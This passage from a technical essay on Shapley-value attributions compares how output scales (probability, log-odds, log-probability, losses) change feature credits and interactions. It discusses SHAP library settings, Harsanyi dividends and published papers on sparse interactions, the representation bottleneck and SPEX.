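Log-odds of 2 correspond to a probability of 0.881, well above the average of 0.741. Saturation again causes the difference, because raising the log-odds from 2 to 4 adds only 0.101 to the probability, while lowering them to 0 removes 0.381.

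If every stand-in gives a probability above 0.5, the log-odds of the average probability are lower than the average log-odds. If every probability is below 0.5, they are higher. When the probabilities fall on both sides, either can be larger. For a narrow spread, with average log-odds $m$ and variance $s^2$, a Taylor expansion gives

$$\text{logit}(\mathbb{E}[P_S]) \approx m - s^2\left(\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

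With $m = 2$ and a standard deviation of 0.5, this is 1.905, compared with an exact value of 1.910 for normally distributed log-odds. The gap from $m$ grows with the variance of whatever is still unknown, so a feature can receive credit just for reducing that variance.

Once all the features are known, there is nothing left to average, so the two log-odds functions give the same $v(N)$, and so do the two losses. Within each pair, $v(\emptyset)$ generally differs, so the total divided among the features differs too.

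### Jensen's inequality and the two losses

For any convex function, the average of the function's values is at least as large as the function of the average. This is Jensen's inequality. The curve $-\ln p$ is convex, so

$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln P_S] \ge -\ln \mathbb{E}[P_S],$$

with equality only if every stand-in gives the same probability.

For the loss of the average prediction, we average the label's probability over the stand-ins and then compute the loss, whereas for the average loss we compute a loss for each stand-in first. A single very low probability therefore raises the average loss more. Suppose the label's probability is 0.9 for 99 stand-ins and 0.00001 for one. The loss of the average prediction is 0.115, but the average loss is 0.219.

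Averaging the losses leaves at least as large a total reduction to divide among the features as taking the loss of the average prediction, because both methods reach the same loss when all features are known. Any difference comes from variation in the predictions across the stand-ins. SAGE takes the loss of the average prediction, and its link to mutual information depends on averaging before computing the loss.

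Jensen's inequality also explains the gap between the two log-odds functions, because log-odds are the difference between the losses under the two possible labels. In the example above, averaging after computing the loss, rather than before, raises the loss by 0.056 if the class is correct and by 1.005 if it isn't. The difference between these increases, 0.949, is the gap between the log-odds of 2 and 1.05.

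### When the log-odds measure evidence about the population

A model's Shapley values equal the weight of evidence averaged over feature orderings if the model's probabilities are accurate and we average them, conditional on the known features, before taking log-odds. This is Proposition 2 of Sudjianto and Burakov's credit paper.

The proof uses the law of total probability, as the mutual-information result for SAGE did:

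$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(Y=1 \mid X) \,\big|\, x_S\big] = P(Y=1 \mid x_S).$$

Subtracting the log-odds of the base rate from the log-odds of the right side gives the weight of evidence in $S$. The base rate cancels, so the model and the weight of evidence have the same Shapley values.

Suppose half of the applicants who share the known features have a 50 percent risk of default and the other half have a 98.2 percent risk. On average, 74.1 percent of the group will default, which is odds of 2.86 to 1, or log-odds of 1.05. Averaging the individual log-odds instead gives 2, which corresponds to a default rate of 88.1 percent. That rate is wrong for the group even though every individual prediction is right.

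The same difference explains why the word in the naive Bayes example had a Shapley value of 2.230, slightly below its weight of evidence of 2.303. That Shapley value was computed from average log-odds. If the classifier's assumptions are true, using the log-odds of the average conditional probability instead gives the word exactly 2.303.

These conditions are sufficient for agreement, but the proposition doesn't establish that they are necessary. Agreement usually fails when stand-ins are drawn without regard to the known features, because they then combine feature values in proportions that don't occur in the population. It also fails when the model is inaccurate, because the attributions then describe what the model implies about the population, which may differ from what the data would show.

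When the base rate changes, the background has to change along with the model. If the share of spam falls from half to 1 percent, the correct adjustment subtracts 4.6 from the log-odds of each coalition, which would take 1.05 to −3.54. If we instead subtract 4.6 from the model's log-odds for each message but keep the old background, the log-odds of the average probability are −1.50. The old background gives too much weight to messages that looked 98.2 percent likely to be spam, which made up half of the matching messages in the old population but make up only about 5 percent in the new one.

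Average log-odds are still useful for explaining why an applicant's score missed the cutoff. Sudjianto and Burakov compare the applicant with 50 applicants who passed, divide the difference in log-odds among the features in each comparison, and average the results. They are explaining a gap between scores, so the intermediate numbers don't need to be default rates.

That calculation is also easier. With six blocks of features, it takes 64 evaluations of the existing model for each comparison. For the evidence, they train 62 regressions to predict the model's probability, one for each coalition except the empty and full ones.

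### Two features at their averages

The effect of reduced uncertainty is easiest to see when every feature has its average value. Kumar and Chandran derived formulas for this case with two independent, normally distributed features. They scaled the features so that the log-odds are $\beta_0 + x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ have mean 0 and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$.

In average log-odds, the Shapley values are simply $x_1$ and $x_2$. For probability, we need the average of a sigmoid over a normal distribution, which has no closed form. Kumar and Chandran therefore replace the sigmoid with a rescaled $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, which has nearly the same shape. Their value functions for the four coalitions then all follow one pattern:

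$$v(S) = \Phi\left(\frac{\beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} x_i}{\sqrt{\lambda + \sum_{i \notin S} \sigma_i^2}}\right), \qquad \lambda = \frac{8}{\pi} \approx 2.55.$$

Knowing a feature adds its value to the fraction's numerator and removes its variance from the denominator. A feature at its mean adds 0 to the numerator, so knowing it only shrinks the denominator. If $\beta_0$ is positive, this makes the fraction larger and raises the probability.

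With $\beta_0 = 1$ and standard deviations of 2 and 1, the formula gives 0.642 with neither feature known, 0.702 with feature 1, 0.652 with feature 2 and 0.735 with both. Feature 1 adds 0.060 if it comes first and 0.083 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.071. Feature 2's is 0.021. Feature 1 has the larger value because knowing it removes four times as much variance.

The formula also covers probit models, which use $\Phi$ instead of the sigmoid. There $\lambda = 1$, the result is exact, and the two values are 0.135 and 0.048. (The logit and probit figures aren't directly comparable, because a logit model needs coefficients about 1.6 times as large to produce a similar curve.)

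The figures below compare all five value functions on the logit model. We computed them by numerically integrating the true sigmoid, which changes feature 2's probability attribution from 0.021 to 0.022. The positive class is the correct label, and we report the losses as log-probabilities.

| Value function | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| Log-odds of the average probability | 0.327 | 0.105 |
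| Average log-odds | 0 | 0 |
| Log-probability of the average prediction | 0.104 | 0.031 |
| Average log-probability | 0.317 | 0.081 |

Only the average log-odds are unaffected by the reduction in uncertainty. The zeros therefore come from averaging on the log-odds scale, where the model is a sum. Expressing the result in log-odds is not enough to produce them if the averaging was done on another scale.

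The two losses disagree more sharply when the negative class is the correct label. Knowing the features raises the average predicted probability of the wrong class, so the log-probability of the average prediction gives them −0.223 and −0.073. The average log-probability gives them 0.317 and 0.081, as if both had helped, because knowing them reduces the spread of the stand-ins and, with it, the heavy losses from the most confident mistakes. I would be wary of using the average log-probability to find features that mislead a model, at least when the background is very varied.

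Variance also matters when the features aren't at their means. If $\beta_0$ is 0 and both features equal 1, they receive equal credit in average log-odds, but the more variable feature gets 0.050 more in probability because knowing its value removes more of the uncertainty about the outcome.

### Attributing the yes-or-no decision

Kumar and Chandran also explain the decision itself, which is 1 if the log-odds reach a cutoff and 0 otherwise. The value of a coalition is then the share of possible cases that the model would accept. With a cutoff of 0, the formula above still works if we set $\lambda$ to 0. In the example with both features at their means, feature 1 receives 0.239 and feature 2 receives 0.089.

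The starting point also changes with the output. The average log-odds are 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.731, but the average probability is 0.638 and the acceptance rate is 0.673. Three charts that each compare a case with "the average" would therefore use different averages. Kumar and Chandran think the resulting attributions cannot be compared with one another.

They illustrate the role of variance with a bank that accepts applicants whose log-odds are at least 0. One applicant has two features, both equal to 0.1, and the intercept is 0. The first feature varies widely among applicants, while the second rarely moves the log-odds by more than 0.1, so knowing the first makes acceptance nearly certain, whereas knowing only the second leaves the outcome almost as uncertain as before. If their standard deviations are 2 and 0.05, the first feature receives an attribution of 0.479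 for the decision and the second 0.021, although each adds 0.1 to the log-odds.

In their simulations with standard deviations of 2 and 1, probability agreed with the decision more often than log-odds did:

| Disagreement with the decision | Average log-odds of 0 | Average log-odds of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, probability | 17.51% | 16.81% |
| Sign, log-odds | 21.63% | 23.94% |
| Most important feature, probability | 3.42% | 5.24% |
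| Most important feature, log-odds | 6.95% | 10.77% |

With standard deviations a hundred times larger, the attributions for the probability and the decision had different signs in only 0.30 percent of cases, and the most important feature was almost always the same. Nearly all the probabilities are then close to 0 or 1, so they are almost the same as the decisions.

These attributions jump at the cutoff because the value of the full coalition switches from 0 to 1 there, while the values of the smaller coalitions change smoothly. The Shapley formula gives the full coalition a weight of $1/n$ for each feature, so with two features, both attributions jump by 0.5.

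In the earlier model with an intercept of 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, a case with $x_1 = -1.5$ and $x_2$ close to 0.5 has attributions of −0.569 and −0.104 just below the cutoff. Just above it, they are −0.069 and 0.396. This negligible change in the input reverses the sign of feature 2's attribution and makes feature 2 the more important feature, while the probability attributions would hardly change.

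Here too, one could average first and then apply the cutoff to each coalition's average probability, which gives each coalition a value of 0 or 1. With both features at their means, all four average probabilities are above 0.5, so every coalition has a value of 1 and both features receive attributions of 0. Kumar and Chandran's version keeps more information because it records how close to certain the decision was for each coalition.

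### What SHAP computes

The SHAP library can produce four of the five value functions, depending on its settings. KernelExplainer, its general-purpose tool, takes any function that returns a number and averages its output over the background. Its "link" option can be "identity" (the default) or "logit". According to SHAP's documentation, the logit link keeps the averages in probability and expresses the explanations in log-odds. If the user's function returns probabilities, this setting gives the log-odds of the average probability.

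To get average log-odds, the user must supply a function that returns log-odds and leave the link at "identity". The difference is easy to miss because both charts have log-odds on the axis. In the example with both features at their means, one chart would show bars of 0.327 and 0.105, and the other would show no bars.

The logit link doesn't automatically satisfy Proposition 2 either. KernelExplainer fills in removed features with values from the background data without regard to the known features, so even with an accurate model, its values match the weight of evidence only in special cases, such as when the features are independent.

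Averaging first gives some protection from infinite log-odds. One background row with a probability of exactly 1 makes the average log-odds infinite, but the log-odds of the average probability stay finite unless every row has a probability of 1. The full coalition has no such protection, because its value is a single prediction. The GitHub issue *KernelShap returns no explanations when link='logit'* reports that a predicted probability of 0 or 1 causes an error, which also prevents explanations for any other cases in the same run. The issue proposes changing the logit function so that the remaining cases can run.

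TreeExplainer, the SHAP library's tool for tree-based models, explains the sum of the trees' outputs in "raw" mode, one of its output modes. For a binary XGBoost classifier, its value function is therefore the average log-odds. SHAP's explainer for linear models uses the same value function for logistic regression if it treats the features as independent.

According to SHAP's documentation for TreeExplainer, the "probability" and "log_loss" modes require a background dataset, with 100 to 1,000 rows recommended. These modes work only with "interventional" removal, which draws replacement values without regard to the known features. Without a background, TreeExplainer can still explain the raw output by using the number of training examples that reached each leaf. Since version 0.47, the default setting has used interventional removal if the user supplies a background and the leaf counts otherwise,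 so adding a background can change the attributions even in raw mode.

In the loss mode, the starting value depends on the label, because the same average applicant has a different loss if they defaulted than if they repaid. The values sum to the log loss, although the documentation describes this mode as explaining the logarithm of the loss. A positive value means that the feature made the prediction worse.

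| Setting | Value function |
|---|---|
| KernelExplainer, function returns probability, identity link | Average probability |
| KernelExplainer, function returns probability, logit link | Log-odds of the average probability |
| KernelExplainer, function returns log-odds, identity link | Average log-odds |
| TreeExplainer, raw, binary XGBoost model | Average log-odds |
| TreeExplainer, probability | Average probability |
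| TreeExplainer, log_loss | Average loss |

The last two rows give the target, which Lundberg and colleagues' rescaling method only approximates. The library checks that the attributions add up to the prediction, but only for the raw output. Even a correct sum wouldn't show that the individual attributions are right, since rescaling guarantees the sum.

Software built on these tools can mix the units. DataRobot's *SHAP reference*, the documentation for a commercial machine-learning platform, says that attributions are in the units of the prediction with SHAP's permutation method, but in log-odds for most binary classifiers with the tree or neural-network method. It gives the sum of the log-odds attributions as the log-odds of the prediction minus the log-odds of the average prediction. This formula starts from the log-odds of the average probability, whereas TreeExplainer's raw mode starts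 from the average of the raw outputs. In the example with two normal features, these starting values would be 0.568 and 1, respectively, so an analyst who used the wrong one would find 0.432 log-odds units unexplained.

### Why the logistic function can't convert the bars

Putting each log-odds attribution through the logistic function doesn't give valid attributions for the probability. In the spam filter, this turns 2 and 3 into 0.881 and 0.953, which add up to 1.83, although the probability rose by only 0.713. A feature with no effect would receive 0.5, since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. According to SHAP's documentation, users should apply the function to the sum of the attributions and the starting value. This recovers the predicted probability, 0.982 for the spam filter, but doesn't divide it among the features.

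A more careful conversion adds the log-odds attributions one at a time, records how much each changes the probability, and averages over all orders. For the spam filter, this gives the correct 0.282 and 0.431, because the features are additive in log-odds and there is a single baseline. It fails when features interact, as in the three-feature model, and averaging over a background dataset can make it fail even without interactions. For example, when both features are at their means, both log-odds attributions are 0. Any conversion that starts from the average log-odds of 1 and adds these attributions leaves the probability unchanged, so it gives 0 for both features, while the correct probability attributions are 0.071 and 0.022.

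Interpret-Community's *interpret_community.shap.tree_explainer module* has a "probability" option that, according to its documentation, approximately scales the raw log-odds values to probabilities. TreeExplainer has a mode with the same name that uses a background dataset. Two analysts who choose "probability" for the same model can therefore get different attributions, even if both sets add up to the same total.

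## How the output function creates and removes interactions

The spam filter's two features have a Harsanyi dividend of $4 - 1 - 2 + (-1) = 0$ in log-odds. The dividend is negative on the other two scales.

| Dividend | Log-odds | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ alone | 2 | 0.462 | 1.000 |
| $B$ alone | 3 | 0.612 | 1.186 |
| $A$ and $B$ together | 0 | −0.361 | −0.891 |
| Total | 5 | 0.713 | 1.295 |

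The interaction is half as large as the whole change to be explained when measured in probability, and more than two thirds as large in log-probability. A reader who saw only the log-odds column would conclude that the filter treats the two features separately, whereas either of the other columns would lead them to conclude that the features overlap heavily.

### The curvature rule

Suppose two features add $a$ and $b$ to the log-odds, which start at $t$, and a function $h$ converts log-odds to the scale we want to explain. The dividend is then

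$$h(t+a+b) - h(t+a) - h(t+b) + h(t) = \int_0^a\!\!\int_0^b h''(t+r+s)\,ds\,dr,$$

which is $ab$ times the average curvature of $h$ between the four points. If the curvature keeps the same sign throughout, the interaction has the sign of the curvature times the product of the two effects. Log-odds themselves have no curvature. For the other two scales, differentiating the slopes from the earlier sections gives

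$$\text{probability: } p(1-p)(1-2p), \qquad \text{log-probability: } -p(1-p).$$

The probability curve bends upwards below 0.5 and downwards above it. Two features that both support a class therefore look synergistic when the class is unlikely and redundant when it is likely. The log-probability curve always bends downwards, so two features that support the label always look redundant. If one feature supports the class and the other opposes it, the product $ab$ is negative, which reverses the sign of each interaction.

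The probability often crosses 0.5 as features are added. Even then, because the sigmoid is symmetric, two supporting features look synergistic exactly when the probability with neither feature and the probability with both add up to less than 1, and redundant when they add up to more. The table applies the spam filter's effects of 2 and 3 to different starting points.

| Log-odds with neither | Probability, neither to both | Dividend in probability | Dividend in log-probability |
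|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.0003 to 0.047 | 0.039 | −0.040 |
| −4 | 0.018 to 0.731 | 0.361 | −0.891 |
| −2.5 | 0.076 to 0.924 | 0 | −1.210 |
| −1 | 0.269 to 0.982 | −0.361 | −0.891 |
| 3 | 0.953 to 0.9997 | −0.039 | −0.040 |

The 0.039 in the top row is small, but it is 82 percent of the rise in probability there. If two features each add 4 units to the same starting log-odds of −8, the probability is 0.0003 with neither feature, 0.018 with either one alone and 0.5 with both. These probabilities resemble those of a rule that requires both features, even though each feature adds its 4 units regardless of the other.

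A change in the base rate alone can reverse the sign of the interaction in probability. If the share of spam falls from half to 1 percent, as in the earlier example, the interaction goes from −0.361 to 0.263.

When the features add up in log-odds, their interaction in log-probability is the same for both labels. As with Shapley values, the interaction in log-odds is the log-probability interaction for "spam" minus the one for "not spam", and here that difference is 0. So the newsletter that the filter mistook for spam also has an interaction of −0.891. In this case the negative sign means that each feature lowers the log-probability of "not spam" more when the other is present, not that the features are redundant. $A$ lowers it by 1.000 when it comes first and by 1.891 when $B$ is already present.

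If features interact in log-odds, the output function's curvature changes that interaction and can reverse its sign. In the three-feature model from the discussion of saturation, $A$ and $C$ have a Shapley interaction index of 2.5 in log-odds, which is a strong synergy. Saturation makes the index negative in probability (−0.12) and in log-probability with the positive class as the label (−0.33), so the two features are redundant on those scales.

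### A different model of no interaction on each scale

Whether features interact depends on the scale, and log-odds is no more correct than the other two. For each scale, a model can have no interactions on that scale but have them on the others. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.1 with neither of two features, 0.2 with either one and 0.4 with both. The dividend is 0.1 in probability and 0.17 in log-odds, but 0 in log-probability, because each feature doubles the probability whether or not the other is present.

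Given the first three probabilities, the scales disagree about what "no interaction" would predict for the fourth:

| Scale | Effect of each feature | Probability with both, if nothing interacts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Adds 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | Multiplies the odds by 2.25 | 0.36 |
| Log-probability | Multiplies the probability by 2 | 0.40 |

If the classifier instead gave a probability of 0.33 with both features, they would be synergistic in probability and redundant in log-odds. At 0.38, they would be synergistic in both probability and log-odds but redundant in log-probability.

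A model can be additive in probability, log-probability or log-odds. A forest is additive in probability if it averages the probabilities of its trees and each tree uses only one feature. The chance of catching every connection on a journey is additive in log-probability if the connections are independent, because it is then the product of the chances of catching each one. Independent pieces of evidence add up in log-odds. This is the best reason to look for interactions in log-odds, because an interaction there means that the evidence overlaps or depends on context.

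With cross-entropy, what counts as no interaction also depends on the label. For the four probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, the features don't interact if the positive class is correct. If the negative class is correct, the loss depends on the complementary probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, and the dividend in log-probability is −0.17.

### Removable interactions

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tried to explain neural networks. Suppose a memory technique raises the share of words recalled from 50 to 73 percent in one group and from 88 to 95 percent in another. The first group improves more in percentage points, but both groups improve by about 1 unit of log-odds. Nobody knows whether memory is proportional to the share of words recalled, to its log-odds or to something else.

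In *On Interpretation of Interactions*, Geoffrey Loftus (1978) argued that researchers can't draw conclusions about underlying mental processes from an interaction like this one, since a change of scale could remove it. For *On the Interpretation of Removable Interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2012) looked at citations, textbooks and published articles and questioned students and faculty. They concluded that experimental psychologists were still mostly unaware of this problem.

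Economists had the same argument about logistic regression. Suppose the log-odds are

$$t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \beta_{12}\,x_1 x_2.$$

Many researchers read $\beta_{12}$ as the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Chunrong Ai and Edward Norton (2003), in *Interaction Terms in Logit and Probit Models*, pointed out that it isn't the interaction in probability, which for continuous features is

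$$\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2} = \beta_{12}\,\sigma'(t) + (\beta_1 + \beta_{12}x_2)(\beta_2 + \beta_{12}x_1)\,\sigma''(t).$$

If $\beta_{12}$ is 0, this reduces to $\beta_1\beta_2\,\sigma''(t)$, the curvature rule for very small changes. So two features can interact in probability even when the model has no interaction term, and the sign of the interaction can differ from one case to the next. Ai and Norton found 72 articles in economics journals that used interaction terms in nonlinear models, and reported that none interpreted the coefficient correctly.

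Their paper persuaded many economists to report interactions in probability, but it doesn't show that probability is the right scale. In *Stata Tip 87*, Maarten Buis (2010) recommended reporting effects as odds ratios. The coefficient $\beta_{12}$ then has a direct meaning, because $e^{\beta_{12}}$ is the factor by which one feature multiplies the other's odds ratio. For two yes-or-no features and a baseline of zeros, both approaches compute the dividend, which is $\beta_{12}$ when the output is log-odds and the double difference in probabilities when the output is probability.

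With two features, a change of scale can remove any interaction in which each feature raises the output whether or not the other is present. In that case, $v(\emptyset)$ is the smallest of the four values and $v(\{A,B\})$ is the largest. An increasing transformation only has to preserve their order, so we can map $v(\emptyset)$, $v(\{A\})$ and $v(\{B\})$ to any three numbers in the same order, then choose the fourth to make the dividend 0. The fourth number will still be the largest. The resulting transformation may be one that nobody would choose as an output function. With more features, one transformation has to work for every pair in every context, so it can remove far fewer interactions together.

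### Reversals survive every increasing transformation

Now suppose the output is high when exactly one of two features is present, and low when neither or both are. This is the exclusive-or pattern, for example with log-odds of −2, 2, 2 and −2. $A$ raises the output when $B$ is absent and lowers it when $B$ is present. We can write the dividend as the difference between these two effects:

$$\big[v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{B\})\big] - \big[v(\{A\}) - v(\emptyset)\big].$$

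An increasing transformation can change the size of both brackets but not their signs. The first stays negative and the second positive, so the interaction is negative on every such scale. Its size still depends on the scale, and here it is −8 in log-odds, −1.52 in probability and −4 in log-probability.

If one of the two features reverses its effect when the other is added, their interaction has the same sign in log-odds and probability. In the earlier model where $A$ had a Shapley value of +1 in log-odds and −0.107 in probability, the log-odds are 0 with neither feature, −1 with $A$ alone, 4 with $B$ alone and 7 with both. $A$ therefore lowers the output without $B$ and raises it with $B$. The interaction is positive on both scales, 4 in log-odds and 0.248 in probability, even though the Shapley value of $A$ changes sign.

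An interaction also survives a change of output function if one feature has no effect without the other, because one bracket is then exactly 0 and stays 0. Trained networks rarely produce an exact zero, however. In the example with probabilities of 0.0003, 0.018 and 0.5, the two features' effects simply add in log-odds, yet the effect of one feature without the other is close to zero in probability.

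In language, one word often reverses the effect of another. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) give the example "Her acting never fails to impress" in *SPEX*, a method for finding interactions in long inputs. Masking "never" changes the model's prediction from positive to negative. The word "fails" presumably lowers the score when "never" is masked but not when it is present. If "fails" raises the score when "never" is present, the interaction has the same sign for any increasing function of the score.

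### Few interactions, counted in log-odds

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has published more than twenty papers that use interactions to explain what neural networks learn. A central claim is that a trained network uses only a few interactions. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) define an interaction as a Harsanyi dividend. Each of the $2^n$ coalitions has one, but most were close to 0 in their experiments with networks for images, 3D shapes and tables. They call a dividend salient if its absolute value is more than 5 percent of the largest absolute value.

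They ran three language models on 1,000 sentences from a question-answering dataset, using ten words from each sentence as features. Of the 1,024 possible interactions per sentence, an average of 29 were salient for OPT-1.3B, 30 for Aquila-7B and 51 for LLaMA-7B.

They also proved an upper bound on the number, under three assumptions:

- No interaction involves more than $M$ features.
- The average output rises with the number of features present.
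- The average output doesn't fall too fast as features are removed. With $m'$ features it is at least $(m'/m)^p$ times what it is with $m$ features, measured from the output with none.

The number of salient interactions among $k$ features then grows at most roughly like $n^{p+\delta}$, where $\delta$ is a correction that depends on the model, unless positive and negative interactions nearly cancel. In the language models $p$ was between about 0.9 and 1.5, and the bound was 184 to 293 interactions, several times the actual numbers. The experiments used $M = 9$, which excludes only the interaction among all ten words. The average output rose steadily in 85 to 90 percent of the sentences. The theorem doesn't apply to the others, but their counts were still low. For LLaMA-7B, for example, the count was 80, compared with 51 in the sentences where the theorem applies.

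For classification, Ren and colleagues take the log-odds of the true class as the output. They don't specify in the main text which number they took from the language models. The theorem applies to any output that satisfies its assumptions, but the choice of output function determines whether the assumptions hold and with what value of $p$.

Two made-up models show how much the output function can change the interactions. In the first, each of ten features adds 1 to log-odds that start at −5, so all ten together raise the probability from 0.007 to 0.993. In the second, each of ten features adds 0.09 to a probability that starts at 0.05. The first model has no interactions in log-odds, and the second has none in probability. The table applies the 5 percent rule to the 1,023 dividends, one for each non-empty set of features.

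| Salient dividends | Log-odds | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features add up in log-odds | 10 | 592 | 351 |
| Features add up in probability | 1,022 | 10 | 1,023 |

The same model can have as few interactions as it has features, or more than half of all possible ones, depending on the output. The curvature rule extends to larger sets and explains why. The dividend of $k$ features is the product of their effects times the average $k$-th derivative of $h$. The sigmoid has nonzero derivatives of every order, and for effects of 1 unit the dividends don't shrink quickly as $k$ grows. In the first model, the dividends in probability are 0.011 for single features and 0.283 for sets of nine. Those for sizes in between alternate in sign and mostly cancel in the total.

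The first model satisfies all three of Ren and colleagues' assumptions on both scales, with $p$ equal to 1 in log-odds, but $p$ has to be 2.9 in probability. The probability bound therefore grows almost with the cube of the number of features and is not very informative when there are only ten.

Sparse interactions in log-odds therefore depend on both the network and the output function. They are still evidence about the network, because the second model shows that log-odds don't make every classifier look sparse. A network trained with cross-entropy combines evidence in its class scores, so log-odds plausibly suit it better than probability does. Confirming this would require counting the interactions of the same networks on both scales, and there seems to be no published test of that kind.

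Ren and colleagues discuss cases in which interactions aren't sparse, such as deciding whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s or recognizing the sky from any one of many blue patches. In these cases, the output function matters little if the network's answers are clear-cut. An output with only two values, say 0.01 and 0.99, still has two values after any transformation, so the transformation multiplies all the dividends by the same constant.

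Noise in the outputs also produces interactions. A dividend for $k$ features adds and subtracts $2^k$ outputs, so if each output has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the dividend for ten features has an error with a standard deviation of 3.2. This is a particular risk for log-odds, which magnify errors in probabilities near 0 or 1.

### Weak interactions in middle-sized contexts

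The same group's other well-known claim concerns the contexts in which two features interact. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, average the interaction of a pair over all contexts of the same size:

$$I^{(m)}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}_{|T|=m}\big[v(T\cup\{i,j\}) - v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\}) + v(T)\big].$$

The order of an interaction is the number $m$ of other features present. The Shapley interaction index is the plain average of $I^{(m)}$ over all orders from 0 to $n-2$. To compare orders, the researchers take the absolute value of $I^{(m)}$, average it over pairs and inputs, and divide the result by its average over all orders.

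They divided each image into patches and replaced the removed ones with the average pixel value. The output they explained was the log-odds of the true class. For each network they used 50 correctly classified images, 200 pairs of neighbouring patches per image, and 100 random contexts for each pair at each of 13 orders. They also tested two networks on tabular data with 10 and 12 features. Interactions were strong when fewer than a tenth or more than nine tenths of the patches or features were present, and weak when about half were. They call this a representation bottleneck and conclude that networks process images differently from people, who learn most about a picture when the number of visible patches rises from a few to about half.

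*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiments to vision transformers, networks for 3D shapes and language models such as BERT. The pattern appeared in all of them. It was present by the tenth pass through the training data and changed little afterwards.

Their explanation is that there are far more contexts of middle size than of any other. During training, each context pushes the network's weights in some direction, and an average over many unrelated pushes is close to 0. If the pushes are independent, average to 0 and have equal variance, the strength with which a network learns interactions of order $m$ is proportional to

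$$\frac{n-m-1}{n(n-1)}\bigg/\sqrt{\binom{n-2}{m}}.$$

With 12 features, order 5 gets 3.4 percent of the learning strength of order 0, and order 10 gets 9.1 percent. With 100 features, the middle orders would get about $3 \times 10^{-15}$ of order 0's strength, far below the measured curves. The researchers match the curves by using a feature count smaller than the real one, arguing that a network's internal representation has fewer dimensions than its input. This makes the feature count a free parameter, so the good fit is weaker evidence than it looks.

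Independence is also a strong assumption, because two contexts that each contain half of the patches share many of them. The researchers checked the other two assumptions on one network. The average push was close to 0, as assumed, but the variance wasn't constant. After 40 passes through the data, the standard deviation along the main direction was 0.40 for small contexts, 0.87 for middle-sized ones and 1.55 for large ones. The researchers argue that this variation is minor compared with the differences in the number of contexts.

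The proof never uses the fact that $v$ is a log-odds. If the explanation is right, the middle orders should be weak for probability and cross-entropy too. But the measured curve also reflects the output function, as the first ten-feature model shows. Its interactions are 0 at every order in log-odds. On the other scales they are:

| Other features present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
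| Probability | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.078 | 0.081 | 0 | −0.081 | −0.078 | −0.042 | −0.018 |
| Log-probability | −0.019 | −0.048 | −0.108 | −0.194 | −0.240 | −0.194 | −0.108 | −0.048 | −0.019 |

The interaction in probability vanishes at the middle order, where the sigmoid changes its direction of curvature, but the interaction in log-probability is strongest there. Curvature alone can therefore create or hide weak interactions at middle orders. I expect the curves for real image networks to change considerably in probability, because a correctly classified image usually has a probability near 0 when almost all patches are missing and near 1 when almost all are present. This saturation would shrink the interactions at the lowest and highest orders, which are the ones that stand out in log-odds.

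Neither paper tests this. In 2021, Deng and colleagues changed how they normalized the interaction strengths and found the same pattern, but they kept log-odds throughout. In their follow-up, they mentioned log-odds as one possible choice of output and varied the networks, datasets and training stage instead. Comparing outputs would need no further model runs, because the researchers already had the probabilities of all the masked images and would only have to apply a different $g$ before subtracting.

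A further experiment in both papers gives some support to the idea that the order of interactions matters. This support is independent of the output function chosen for an explanation, because the experiment measured accuracy, which doesn't depend on that choice. The researchers added terms to the training loss that encouraged or penalized certain orders. AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, stayed between 86.7 and 88.7 percent, but small deliberate distortions of the input had very different effects. For an eight-layer network on census data, accuracy under such an attack was 39.3 percent after normal training, 44.7 percent when training favoured low orders and 2.0 percent when it favoured high ones. The added loss terms used class scores, whereas the interaction curves used log-odds, so two related outputs at least gave consistent results here.

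### Which outputs SPEX and ProxySPEX explain

Computing all dividends is out of the question for a text with hundreds of words. SPEX finds the important interactions without listing all of them, by assuming that there are few. It describes the output as a sum of Fourier terms,

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,F(T),$$

where the coefficient $F(T)$ measures how much the output depends on whether an odd or an even number of the features in $T$ are present. Kang and colleagues choose the masks so that the pattern of outputs works like an error-correcting code, from which an algorithm can decode the sets with large coefficients. They acknowledge that SPEX can fail if the interactions aren't sparse.

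They explain different outputs for different tasks. For film reviews, the output is the logit of the positive class. For generated text, they first let the model answer with the full input. The output is then the average log-probability of that answer's tokens when parts of the input are masked, also called the negative log-perplexity.

That choice affects how to read their results. In one example, a vision-language model describes a picture as "A dog playing with a basketball." SPEX finds positive interactions between the dog and the ball, and negative ones between different parts of the dog, which the researchers interpret as redundancy. If they used log-probability here, as they usually do for generated text, it may account for part of those negative interactions. On that scale, two patches look redundant whenever both support the answer, even if each contributes separate evidence. The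 positive interactions are more informative, because in the simple two-class case the curvature of log-probability pushes them toward negative values.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of model runs by about a factor of ten by fitting boosted trees to the outputs for random masks and reading the Fourier coefficients off the trees. For film reviews, they again explain the class score. For two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP, they name perplexity as the output, whereas the SPEX paper uses negative log-perplexity. Unless this is loose wording, the two papers define interactions differently on the same datasets. Suppose the perplexity of an answer is 8 with neither of two sentences, 4 with either one alone and 2 with both. The sentences then have an interaction of 2 in perplexity and none in log-perplexity. For pictures with captions, the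 output is a contrastive loss, which is low when a model matches each picture with its own caption.

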